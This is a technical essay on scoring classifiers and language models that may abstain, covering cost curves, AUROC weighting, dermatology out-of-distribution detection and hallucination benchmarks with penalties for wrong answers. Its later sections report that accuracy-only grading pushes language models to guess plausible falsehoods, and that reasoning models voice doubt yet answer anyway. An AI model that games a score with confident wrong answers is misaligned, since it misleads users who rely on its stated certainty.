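For a given δ, each threshold still gives a straight line. The lowest line at each u forms the lower envelope, which is the confidence score's cost curve when the developer always uses the best threshold. With δ = 1, the line for accepting ten photographs is flat at 0.2, and the line for accepting four falls from 0.4 to 0, crossing it at u = 0.5. The threshold should therefore become stricter as OOD inputs become more common or more costly, whereas a fixed recall target would leave it unchanged.

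Two studies added a cost of abstention to two-class problems. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, abstained on inputs whose score fell between two thresholds and allowed the cost of abstaining to differ between positives and negatives. Friedel (2005), in *On Abstaining Classifiers*, used a similar window of scores but assumed one cost for both classes, reasoning that the true class is generally unknown when the classifier abstains. Both studies dealt with class proportions and misclassification costs, not OOD inputs.

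They arrived at the same condition for when abstention can be worthwhile. If a missed positive costs A, a false alarm costs B and each abstention costs the same, abstention can pay only if it costs no more than

AB / (A + B)

The classifier can always guess, so abstaining is worthwhile only if it costs less than the better guess. If an input is positive with probability p, calling it negative costs pA on average and calling it positive costs (1 − p)B. The lower of these two costs is greatest when they are equal, at AB/(A + B). With A = 4 and B = 1, an abstention that costs more than 0.8 is never worthwhile, even though a missed positive costs 4. If both mistakes cost 1, the limit is 0.5.

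This limit does not apply to OOD inputs. No known label fits them, so accepting one costs c whatever label the classifier gives it. Rejecting an input that is certainly OOD lowers the total cost whenever the rejection costs less than c.

Pietraszek tested his method on 15 datasets with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. In 152 of 180 runs, the abstaining classifier had a significantly lower cost than the best version that always answered. But the chosen cost of abstention had a large effect on how many inputs the classifier rejected, and he thought users in many fields would find this cost difficult to estimate. He therefore offered another option, in which users limit the fraction of rejected inputs instead of setting a cost for abstention. With this option, the abstaining classifier did significantly better in 179 of 180 runs. This second test is less demanding because it measures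 the cost per answered input and assigns no cost to abstaining.

The number of dimensions the plot needs also depends on which rejections have a cost. In the formula above, only lost correct predictions do, so u and δ are enough. If a person reviews every rejected input at a cost r, rejected OOD inputs also have a cost, and the right end of the line moves from o to o + (r/c)(1 − o). Two deployments with the same u but different values of c can then require different methods. Friedel used three-dimensional cost curves for a comparable problem with unknown costs. One version leaves both the costs and the class proportions open, and the other fixes the class proportions.

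### When rejecting everything is cheaper

Drummond and Holte compare every classifier with two trivial ones, each of which always predicts a single class. A classifier's operating range is the range of class mixes and cost ratios in which it beats both. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of an earlier experiment on sonar signals, which tested classifiers at cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. At the two most extreme ratios, a trivial classifier had a lower cost than any of the decision trees trained by oversampling (repeating examples of one class). A table of the trees' costs at those ratios would still have ranked them, without showing that a trivial classifier did better.

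For an abstaining classifier, the trivial policies are to accept everything and to reject everything. Rejecting everything has a scaled cost of (1 − u)δ(1 − ε), which falls to zero as u approaches 1. For the ResNet-50 at 95% recall, it becomes the cheaper policy above these values of u:

| Lost correct prediction relative to an accepted ID error, δ | MSP | Energy | SIRC (entropy, Residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
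| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Energy overtakes MSP at u = 0.297, but with δ = 0.2, rejecting everything already costs less than using either score by that point. With δ = 1, Energy is better than both MSP and total rejection for u between 0.30 and 0.64. MSP's regret is largest at u = 1, where again none of these scores should be used at 95% recall. Regret should therefore be calculated only over values of u at which the system would be used.

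In practice, a developer would respond to a high u by raising the threshold before shutting the system down. The published averages are for 95% recall, so they can't show how the scores would compare at the higher threshold. Comparing them there requires acceptance rates at many thresholds, from which one can draw each score's lower envelope.

The lower envelope is too favourable if the evaluator uses the same test data to choose the best threshold and to measure its cost. Drummond and Holte recommend testing again on fresh data. Calculating the threshold from the class proportions and costs avoids this bias but can work poorly. In one of their examples, they did this for a naive Bayes classifier. The threshold would have been right if the classifier's probabilities were accurate, but it was clearly worse than the best available threshold except in a narrow range around 0.45 on the horizontal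 axis. Below 0.2 and above 0.7, it was considerably worse than a trivial classifier.

Cost curves are also inconvenient for a fixed rejection budget. A threshold that keeps coverage at 80% must change whenever the OOD share does, which changes the acceptance rates and turns the cost line into a curve. Drummond and Holte found the same difficulty when a workforce can handle only a fixed number of cases. On their plot, this requirement corresponds to a point outside the normal range of the horizontal axis, and they prefer ROC plots for this case.

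### The cost ratios behind AUROC

If a developer always uses the threshold with the lowest cost, each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio, so averaging over thresholds also averages over cost ratios. The weights in that average depend on how the classifier's scores are distributed. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, concluded that AUROC therefore weights cost ratios differently for different classifiers. His argument was about two classes, but it also applies when the two groups are correct predictions and inputs that should be rejected.

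An invented example compares two scores on equal numbers of correct predictions and inputs that should be rejected. When the rule accepts a fraction *a* of the correct predictions, it also accepts a fraction *a*¹⁰ of the other inputs with the first score and *a*³ with the second. The AUROCs are 0.91 and 0.75. If a wrong acceptance costs nine times as much as a lost correct prediction, the best threshold for the first score minimises (1 − *a*) + 9*a*¹⁰, which gives *a* = 0.61. For the second score it minimises (1 − *a*) + 9*a*³, which gives *a* = 0.19. Stricter thresholds are best for cost ratios above nine. If we draw thresholds from the scores of all inputs, these stricter thresholds make up 31% of the total for the first score and 10% for the second.

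If we interpret AUROC as an average of the lowest achievable costs, it therefore gives cost ratios above nine three times as much weight for the first score as for the second. But the cost of a mistake depends on the application, not on the confidence score. Hand's alternative uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended AUROC in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. AUROC also corresponds to an expected cost if one draws the threshold at random from the inputs' scores instead of choosing it to minimise cost, and the assumed costs are then the same for every classifier. The derivation of AUGRC in the previous section uses the same kind of random draw. This answers the objection that AUROC is inconsistent, but few developers would set a threshold at random when they have even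 a rough idea of u.

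## Skin-condition classifiers, rare diseases and clinical costs

In dermatology, many OOD inputs are photographs from patients whose conditions the classifier never learned because its developer had too few examples. Each of these conditions is rare, but there are many of them. Guha Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, mention a dermatology study in which hundreds of rare conditions together made up about 20% of cases. The article summarises their group's work at Google, *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), which assigns a cost to each kind of mistake.

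The dataset has 26 known conditions with at least 100 cases each. The other 199 conditions are OOD. The group split these among the training, validation and test sets without overlap, so the classifier trains on 68 rare conditions and the test set contains 65 others.

The baseline puts all the rare training conditions in a single reject class, here called a "reject bucket", like the one in the earlier CIFAR-100 experiments. The group's method, hierarchical outlier detection (HOD), gives each rare training condition its own output and sums the probabilities of these outputs to get the OOD score. Suppose a photograph gets 0.3 for eczema, 0.2 for psoriasis and 0.01 for each of fifty rare conditions. The OOD score is 0.5, even though no single rare condition is likely. Training rewards the network both for naming the exact condition and for correctly classifying the case as known or rare.

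HOD raised the AUROC for OOD detection from 75.6% to 79.4% with the same pre-trained network, and by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points with three other kinds of pre-training. An AUROC of 79.4% means that if we pair a case of a known condition with a case of an unseen one, the OOD score still ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five.

### The penalties

Guha Roy and Ren assign a cost of 1 both to misdiagnosing a known condition and to labelling an unseen condition as a known one. Abstaining on a known condition costs 0.5, even if the classifier would have mislabelled it. Correct diagnoses and abstentions on unseen conditions cost nothing. Accepted ID errors and accepted OOD inputs therefore cost the same, as they do at c = 0.5.

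Guha Roy and Ren report that their method has a lower overall penalty than the reject bucket at every level of outlier recall, the fraction of unseen conditions that the classifier rejects. They plot curves and give no table of the underlying mistakes, but the ranking holds for any OOD share and any OOD penalty, because two methods with the same outlier recall accept equally many unseen conditions and incur the same penalty for them. The ranking could change with the penalty for abstaining on known conditions, because one method may make fewer wrong diagnoses but abstain more often.

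A hospital can rarely match outlier recalls, since that takes labelled cases of conditions the system has never seen. It is more likely to compare systems at the thresholds their makers chose. Take two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions: right diagnosis | 60% | 52% |
| Known conditions: wrong diagnosis | 8% | 6% |
| Known conditions: abstains | 32% | 42% |
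| Unseen conditions: accepts | 30% | 23% |

The next table gives the cost per 100 cases. Its first row uses the published penalties and the Google test set's OOD share of 44%. Each later row changes one value.

| | System A | System B | Reject every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published penalties, 44% OOD | 26.6 | 25.2 | 28.0 |
| Abstaining on a known condition costs 0.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 50.4 |
| Accepting an unseen condition costs 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 28.0 |
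| OOD share of 20% | 25.2 | 26.2 | 40.0 |

B has a lower cost than A in the first row, but any one of the three changes gives A the lower cost, though only narrowly for the second. The ranking reverses at an abstention penalty of 0.75 or an OOD share of 30%. With 44% OOD cases, B's cost is only slightly lower than that of sending every patient to a dermatologist (last column), because abstaining on unseen conditions carries no penalty. With 20%, both systems have a much lower cost than sending every patient.

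### Why the test set has so many rare cases

The Google test set contains 1,192 cases of known conditions and 937 of unseen ones. The share of cases with a rare condition is twice as high as in the whole dataset, where it is only 21.7%, because the group put about 78% of the cases of known conditions into the training set but spread the rare ones almost evenly over all three sets. This gives a more precise estimate of the acceptance rate for unseen conditions, but the mix of cases differs from that in a clinic.

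The difference affects the best threshold as well as the score. Under the published penalties, the optimal rule abstains when r + wg exceeds 0.5, where r is the error probability, g is the density ratio and w is the number of OOD cases per ID case. In the test set w is 0.79, and in the whole dataset it is 0.28. For a case with r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, r + wg is 0.69 at the first mix and 0.44 at the second. A developer who chose the rule for the test mix would send this patient to a dermatologist, although accepting the diagnosis would have a lower expected penalty at the mix of the whole dataset.

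### Risk-coverage curves at an OOD share of one half

Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, test a wider range of OOD images. Their system combines three classifiers, which give different weight to common and rare known classes, with a fourth that only separates ID from OOD images. They train a separate version for photographs of the retina, for skin lesions (a dataset called ISIC2019) and for colorectal tissue. The AUROCs for OOD detection are:

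| OOD images | Retina | Skin | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes from the same dataset ("open set") | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Near: another device, stain or type of image | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Near: a larger change of technique or body part | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Corrupted images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Far: everyday photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is closest to the problem of rare diseases, and its skin result is hardly better than chance. When the system accepts 95% of known lesions, it also accepts 94.7% of lesions from unseen classes. If a fifth of patients had such a lesion, they would still make up about a fifth of the accepted cases. The average AUROC for skin, 0.87, does not reflect this failure. The perfect result on everyday photographs is also less impressive than it looks, because the fourth classifier was trained on everyday photographs.

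Some of the other rows reward abstentions that a clinic might not want. The first "near" set for skin consists of phone photographs of lesions, including similar skin cancers, so a known label can be correct. A known label can also be correct for a corrupted image of a known lesion, as it was for the noisy CIFAR-100 copies. The AUROC rewards rejecting all of these images. The skin dataset's class list also names melanoma as both known and unseen, which is probably a misprint, since the dataset has eight categories and the list names only seven.

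Anudeep and Sundaresan use equal numbers of ID and OOD images for their risk-coverage curves, so π is 0.5 in every test. For the retinal images, risk stays close to zero up to a coverage of about 0.5 with far OOD images and both kinds of near OOD image. They interpret zero risk up to that coverage as perfect separation.

A doctor can treat 0.5 as a safe coverage only if wrong diagnoses of known conditions do not count. The retina classifier labels 66.5% of ID images correctly, so correct predictions make up only 33% of the mixed test. Above a coverage of 0.33, even a perfect selector has to accept wrong labels, and at 0.5 at least a third of its accepted labels would be wrong. The curves must therefore show the fraction of accepted images that are OOD, which corresponds to c = 1.

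The position of the bend also depends on the mix. For the skin classifier, which labels 72.9% of ID images correctly, a perfect selector could keep the risk at zero up to these coverages:

| OOD share | If only accepted OOD images count | If wrong diagnoses count too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Using the same share of OOD images makes the curves for different kinds of OOD image comparable within a dataset. But the curves rise after 0.5 because of the sampling, and they would rise later in a clinic with fewer OOD cases.

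The open-set curve for the retina is harder to explain. It reportedly stays near zero up to a coverage of about 0.3, which in this test means that about 60% of ID images rank above almost all unseen ones. For the AUROC to be 0.60, as reported, nearly all the remaining ID images would have to rank below nearly all the unseen ones. The curve and the AUROC may use different confidence scores, or chance may contribute, since this test has only 113 unseen images.

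### From the test mix to the clinic mix

Correcting the OOD share is simple if the acceptance rates stay the same. In the Google test set, counting each unseen case as 0.32 of a case would reduce the share from 44% to 20%. But the mix of known conditions can also differ between the test set and the clinic, which can change the error rate ε.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, measured this effect on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their measure was top-3 accuracy, the fraction of cases in which the model's three best guesses include the main diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists. They then resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data:

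| | Clinic mix | Development mix |
|---|---|---|
| Model, clinicians' photographs | 74% | 84% |
| Model, patients' photographs | 71% | 79% |
| Dermatologists, clinicians' photographs | 79% | 77% |
| Dermatologists, patients' photographs | 87% | 89% |

Both columns show results for the same model. A test at the development mix would have overstated its accuracy in these clinics by eight to ten percentage points. On clinicians' photographs, it would also have placed the model ahead of the dermatologists, when it was in fact behind them. The Google test set may err in the other direction by making unseen conditions look more common than they are. Whether a test overstates or understates a classifier's performance therefore depends on which part of the mix is wrong.

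Researchers often have good reasons to collect a higher proportion of rare cases than a clinic would see. Rikhye and colleagues included only 20% of the available eczema cases and half of the cases of two other common diagnoses, to leave room for rarer ones. They then adjusted the results for this sampling. In such an adjustment, each included eczema case counts as five. This method requires a known sampling rate for each condition, and it cannot account for conditions missing from the study.

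The developer can also change the classifier. When Rikhye and colleagues retrained only its last layer with additional examples of rarer conditions, top-3 accuracy at the clinic mix rose to 86% for clinicians' photographs and 84% for patients'. Enough new cases can turn an OOD condition into a known one, which lowers π.

### Mistakes of unequal gravity

A penalty of 1 for every wrong diagnosis gives confusing two mild rashes the same weight as missing a melanoma. Other dermatology studies make finer distinctions. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* tests a system that recognises 184 conditions and counts every case outside them as an error, but for cancer it uses a separate score that adds the outputs for malignant conditions to a fifth of the outputs for premalignant ones. Rikhye and colleagues let the number of suggested diagnoses vary from case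 to case, and chose the threshold that controls this number partly to avoid missing high-risk conditions such as certain skin cancers.

The optimal rule can account for such differences by using the expected cost of the predicted label instead of its error probability. This expected cost is the sum, over all other conditions, of each condition's probability times the cost of missing it. In an invented example, one photograph shows a harmless growth with probability 0.95 and a melanoma with probability 0.05, while another shows eczema with probability 0.6 and psoriasis with probability 0.4. If every mistake costs 1, the expected costs are 0.05 and 0.40, and the second patient should see a dermatologist first. If a missed melanoma costs 20, the first figure rises to 1.0 and the order reverses. With an abstention penalty of 0.5, a 2.5% chance of melanoma would then be enough to justify a referral.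 The best label can also change, because the most probable diagnosis does not always have the lowest expected cost.

The same problem affects c. An unseen condition can be a rare cancer or a harmless rash, so two methods that each accept ten unseen cases may accept very different ones. A single c works as an average only if the methods accept similar proportions of serious and minor cases. The same applies to 1 − c, the single cost for ID errors.

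### Who should set the costs

Guha Roy and Ren justify their penalties mainly by the effect on users' trust, and they call the numbers simplifications. Trust matters to a developer, but it is a poor measure of harm to patients. For example, if a classifier misses a cancer and nobody notices for a year, the user's trust may change little during that year.

Dermatologists are well placed to judge how serious a mistake is. Three of them helped sort lesions into benign and malignant groups for *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Risk Prioritization*, and growths of unclear behaviour went into the malignant group. In a system that prioritizes referrals, this amounts to a decision about error costs, because it treats some lesions as more urgent than necessary to avoid missing a cancer. The cost of abstaining depends more on the clinic. A referral is a small burden on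 a patient if an appointment is available tomorrow and a much larger one if the wait is six months, so the clinic and its patients should help set that cost.

Another option is to copy the trade-off doctors already make. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* uses one threshold for malignancy that gives a sensitivity of 90%, chosen because attending dermatologists had reached about that level. This avoids having to specify a cost, but the system reproduces whatever trade-off those doctors made, and the sensitivity target doesn't provide a value of c for unseen conditions.

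If the parties cannot agree on one abstention penalty, they can agree on a range and compare each system's largest regret within it. They should settle the range before seeing the results, because it would be easy to find a clinical reason for a penalty that favors either system. In the invented comparison above, system B is the better choice at a penalty of 0.7 and system A at 0.8.

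## Language models that may decline to answer

In the earlier sections, no known label fitted an OOD input, so classifying such an input was always a mistake. Language models, however, can correctly answer some questions unlike those they were trained on. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often answers to unfamiliar questions are wrong, as well as how common those questions are and the cost of a wrong answer.

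### A mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this case with BERT, an early language model. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to select the part of the passage that answers each question. Each test set combines 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, so π is 0.5. The model answers 81% of SQuAD questions correctly. Its accuracy on the other datasets averages 39%, ranging from 18% on SearchQA to 48% on TriviaQA.

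Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, the calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five largest softmax probabilities. Half of its training examples come from SQuAD and half from a third dataset, which stands for the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee. That dataset is never the one that supplies the OOD test questions. Averaged over all 20 pairings, the results are:

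| Method | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.205 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP, with BERT also trained on the third dataset | 0.196 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 0.193 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 0.185 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect selector for the SQuAD-trained BERT | 0.096 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

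MSP does poorly because the same score corresponds to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. At an MSP of 0.6, about 80% of answers to SQuAD questions are right, compared with 45% for unfamiliar questions. MSP ranks two such questions equally, although the SQuAD question should rank higher.

This problem arises only when in-distribution and OOD inputs are mixed. Kamath and colleagues varied the OOD share from 0 to 1 in both the calibrator's training data and the test data. The calibrator had almost no advantage over MSP at either end, and its advantage was largest in between. The experiment does not show how well a calibrator trained on one mix works on another.

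The ranking of methods depended on which extra data the developer had. With 2,000 questions from a third dataset, training the calibrator on them gave a better AURC than adding them to BERT's training data (0.185 against 0.196). With examples from the dataset that supplied the OOD test questions, adding them to BERT's training data and using MSP was better (0.164 against 0.179).

### Risk when some OOD answers are right

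Let η be the fraction of OOD inputs that the model would answer wrongly if it had to answer all of them. The rule accepts a fraction b of the OOD inputs it would answer correctly and a fraction o of those it would answer wrongly. The cost c now applies only to an accepted wrong answer. Then

coverage = (1 − π)[(1 − ε)a + εe] + π[(1 − η)b + ηo]

selective risk = [(1 − π)(1 − c)εe + πcηo] / coverage

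With η = 1, both formulas reduce to the earlier ones. The share of inputs that a perfect selector would reject falls to q = (1 − π)ε + πη. For the BERT model, ε is 0.19 and η is 0.61 on average. If every wrong answer costs 1, the best achievable values are:

| OOD share, π | OOD answers counted as errors | Share to reject, q | Lowest possible AURC | Largest possible coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
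| 0.1 | all | 0.271 | 0.041 | 91% |
| 0.1 | wrong ones only | 0.233 | 0.029 | 96% |
| 0.5 | all | 0.595 | 0.229 | 51% |
| 0.5 | wrong ones only | 0.401 | 0.096 | 75% |

The last row reproduces the published figures for a perfect selector. The calibrator covers 56% of the mixed test at 80% accuracy. If the evaluator counted every OOD answer as an error, no selector could cover more than 51% at that accuracy. A perfect OOD detector would be a worse choice here than the calibrator because it would accept all the SQuAD questions and nothing else, covering 50% of the test at 81% accuracy.

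Rejecting an OOD input also has a cost now, because the answer might have been right. Let h(x) be the probability that the answer to x is wrong if x is OOD. In the optimal rule, g becomes g·h, so an unfamiliar question counts against acceptance only as far as the model is likely to get it wrong. With equal costs and a limit on all rejections, the rule should reject the inputs with the highest

[r + πgh/(1 − π)] / [1 + πg/(1 − π)]

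This is the overall probability that the answer is wrong, which the calibrator tries to estimate. If the chance of a wrong answer depends on the question and not on where it came from, h equals r and the expression reduces to r, so the OOD share has no effect on the ranking. BERT's MSP cannot replace r here because it is far too high on unfamiliar questions.

A lower η also changes the OOD share at which one score overtakes another. Suppose the ImageNet network had labelled 39% of the OOD images correctly, and each score accepted correctly and incorrectly labelled OOD images at the same rate. Energy would then accept fewer wrong labels than MSP only when OOD images made up more than 41% of the inputs, instead of 30%, and it would reject more correct labels.

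The measured η depends on how answers are graded. Kamath and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly. In one pairing, they read 100 of the confident "errors" and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or differed from the reference only in where the answer began or ended.

### Shifted images and synthetic text

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) make the same correction for classifiers in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. Like Jaeger and colleagues, they count only wrong labels as errors, so accepting a blurred photograph of a dog is a mistake only if the classifier mislabels it. If a fifth of OOD inputs have no known label and the classifier mislabels 40% of the rest, η is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

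Low risk often matters more than high coverage in uses such as medical diagnosis, so Liang and colleagues also report the average selective risk over coverages from zero up to a chosen limit. They propose confidence scores based on margins between logits, because multiplying all the logits by a constant can change how softmax scores rank inputs but doesn't change how margins rank them.

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a language model to write artificial out-of-distribution (OOD) text, then trained a classifier with an extra class for that text. In one task, the classifier separates toxic from harmless online comments, and the OOD inputs are school mathematics problems. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution comments, the ordinary classifier accepts all the mathematics problems when scored by maximum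 softmax probability and 96% when scored by Energy. The classifier with the extra class accepts none of them.

However, a mathematics problem is not toxic, so "harmless" would be a correct label. Abbas and colleagues want to detect such text because running it through a toxicity filter wastes computation. That is a reasonable aim, but accepting such text does a different and probably much smaller harm than missing a toxic comment.

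The synthetic data help less when the OOD text resembles the known text, and they can lower the classifier's ID accuracy. In one test on harmful replies, the OOD inputs come from other categories of harm. The new classifier accepts 56% of them, compared with 90% for MSP, but its ID accuracy is 69%, compared with 84%. If both classifiers accept 95% of their ID errors and every accepted OOD input counts as an error, the older classifier wrongly accepts fewer inputs until about 29% of inputs are OOD. Abbas and colleagues say ID accuracy is equal or better in nearly all the pairs, but in their table it is higher than the baseline's in only two of eight.

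### A stated penalty for wrong answers

Chatbot evaluations usually give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to produce plausible falsehoods, because a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

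They propose to add a confidence target t to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explains that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats declining only when p exceeds t. This is Chow's rule with the error cost stated in the question. The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. For a target of 0.75, the 2025 text lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the later journal version.

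Kalai and colleagues state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt so that one model can, in principle, do best at every penalty by changing how often it answers. When the penalty is not stated, a model that answers often and one that answers less often each do best at some penalties, and neither is better in general.

### Two models and a share of unanswerable questions

Some questions have no correct answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or omit a necessary fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, gives this as the reason accuracy can never reach 100%. Unanswerable questions are like the OOD images in earlier sections, since η is 1 and every answer is an error. Below, π is the share of unanswerable questions and L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

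Take two invented models that do not adjust to the penalty. On answerable questions, model A gets 70% right and 30% wrong. Model B gets 55% right and 5% wrong, and declines 40%. On unanswerable questions, A always answers and B answers 40%. Their average scores per question are

A: (1 − π)(0.70 − 0.30L) − πL

B: (1 − π)(0.55 − 0.05L) − 0.4πL

With no unanswerable questions, B gives up 15 correct answers per 100 to avoid 25 wrong ones, so it leads once the penalty exceeds 0.6. At a lower penalty, B leads when

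π/(1 − π) > (0.15 − 0.25L) / (0.6L)

With a penalty of 0.25, the right side is 0.583, and B leads once about 37% of questions are unanswerable. With a penalty of 0.5, B leads once about 8% are unanswerable. With no penalty, A leads on any test that contains answerable questions.

| Penalty, L | None unanswerable: A, B | 20% unanswerable: A, B | 50% unanswerable: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.35, 0.28 |
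| 0.25 | 0.63, 0.54 | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.19, 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.32 | −0.30, 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.20, 0.40 | −0.76, 0.08 | −1.60, −0.40 |

A model that always declines scores zero. At a penalty of 3, that is higher than A's score on all three mixes, and higher than B's when more than a quarter of questions are unanswerable.

When scores are averaged over several penalties, the choice of scale can change which model ranks higher. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. This is the 2025 score multiplied by 1 − t, so the two rank models the same way at any single target. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which scores open models under stated targets, reports results on two scales because the possible gain over always declining shrinks as t rises. On a test without unanswerable questions,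 averaging the 2025 score over targets of 0 and 0.7 gives A 0.35 and B 0.49. If declining earns t points and a wrong answer earns none, A is slightly ahead, with 0.70 to B's 0.69.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, which contain answerable questions as well as more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions have unknown answers, false premises, missing context or unclear intent, ask for subjective judgements, or concern events after the model's training. In three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues paired each selected mathematics or science problem with a copy that lacks the necessary context, so half of the questions are unanswerable.

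Their main measure is abstention recall, the fraction of unanswerable questions that a model declines, or 1 − o in the notation here. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another, whose medical questions lack necessary details. Larger versions of the Llama model were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning had 24% lower recall on average than the models they were built from, and their recall was lower even on mathematics. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models represent internally that a problem cannot be solved but fail to decline it.

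These results fit the argument about incentives. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model at successive stages of training and found that recall fell after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers. But this evidence is indirect, because they did not repeat that stage with a reward for declining to answer.

Abstention recall does not depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable, and wrong answers to answerable questions do not lower it. In the invented example, B has a recall of 60%, A has 0%, and a model that declines everything has 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the fraction of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and found it generally high. Precision does depend on the share of unanswerable questions, and for B it would be 60% if half of the questions were unanswerable and 7% if only one in twenty were.

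Precision also counts a sensible abstention as a mistake. Suppose B is model A with a stricter threshold. For every 100 answerable questions, B abstains on 40 and avoids 25 wrong answers, but all 40 abstentions lower its precision because the questions have answers. OOD detection likewise counts it as a mistake to reject an ID input that the model would have misclassified. Kamath and colleagues had already found that avoiding wrong answers and recognising unanswerable questions need different abilities. When they used the calibrator to recognise unanswerable questions that closely resembled SQuAD's, it scored 54.0%, little better than the 48.9% from always choosing the more common outcome.

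A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample, which adds some uncertainty to the results. If it mislabelled abstentions and other replies at the same rate, a true recall of 20% would appear as 27%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found a much larger effect from grading in one case. For OLMo 3 at a target of 0.75, two versions of the score differed by 0.309 points, of which 0.273 came from recognising abstentions only by a phrase in the reply's first sentence.

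### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that all have answers. The stated penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 3 or 9. The models declined more often at higher penalties, but all four had negative scores at 3 and 9. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

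They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, this lowered both errors and accuracy, so someone choosing by accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties, it improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at zero penalty is slightly weaker evidence, because there the method selected the better of the two answers instead of declining.

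Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software. Its score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a fixed penalty of 1 and refusals score 0. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the first version in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), when only three models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the rest and GPT-5 to 81%, for net scores of about 0 and −10.

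On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower than on the first version because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it gets 22% of all questions wrong. Carbon gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it does not get right, which together with its net score implies that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

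The two models resemble A and B. Based on the rounded figures, Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 when the penalty is above roughly 0.5. Carbon therefore leads at the leaderboard's penalty of 1, but a penalty below roughly 0.5 would reverse the order. At a penalty of 4, the same answers would give Carbon about 40 points and Fable 5.1 about −20, although a model told about the higher penalty might decline more often.

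*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, so answering is worthwhile when confidence is at least 80%. It tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, including some questions that the documents don't cover. The products are not told the penalty, so the test measures their ordinary behaviour rather than their ability to follow a scoring rule.

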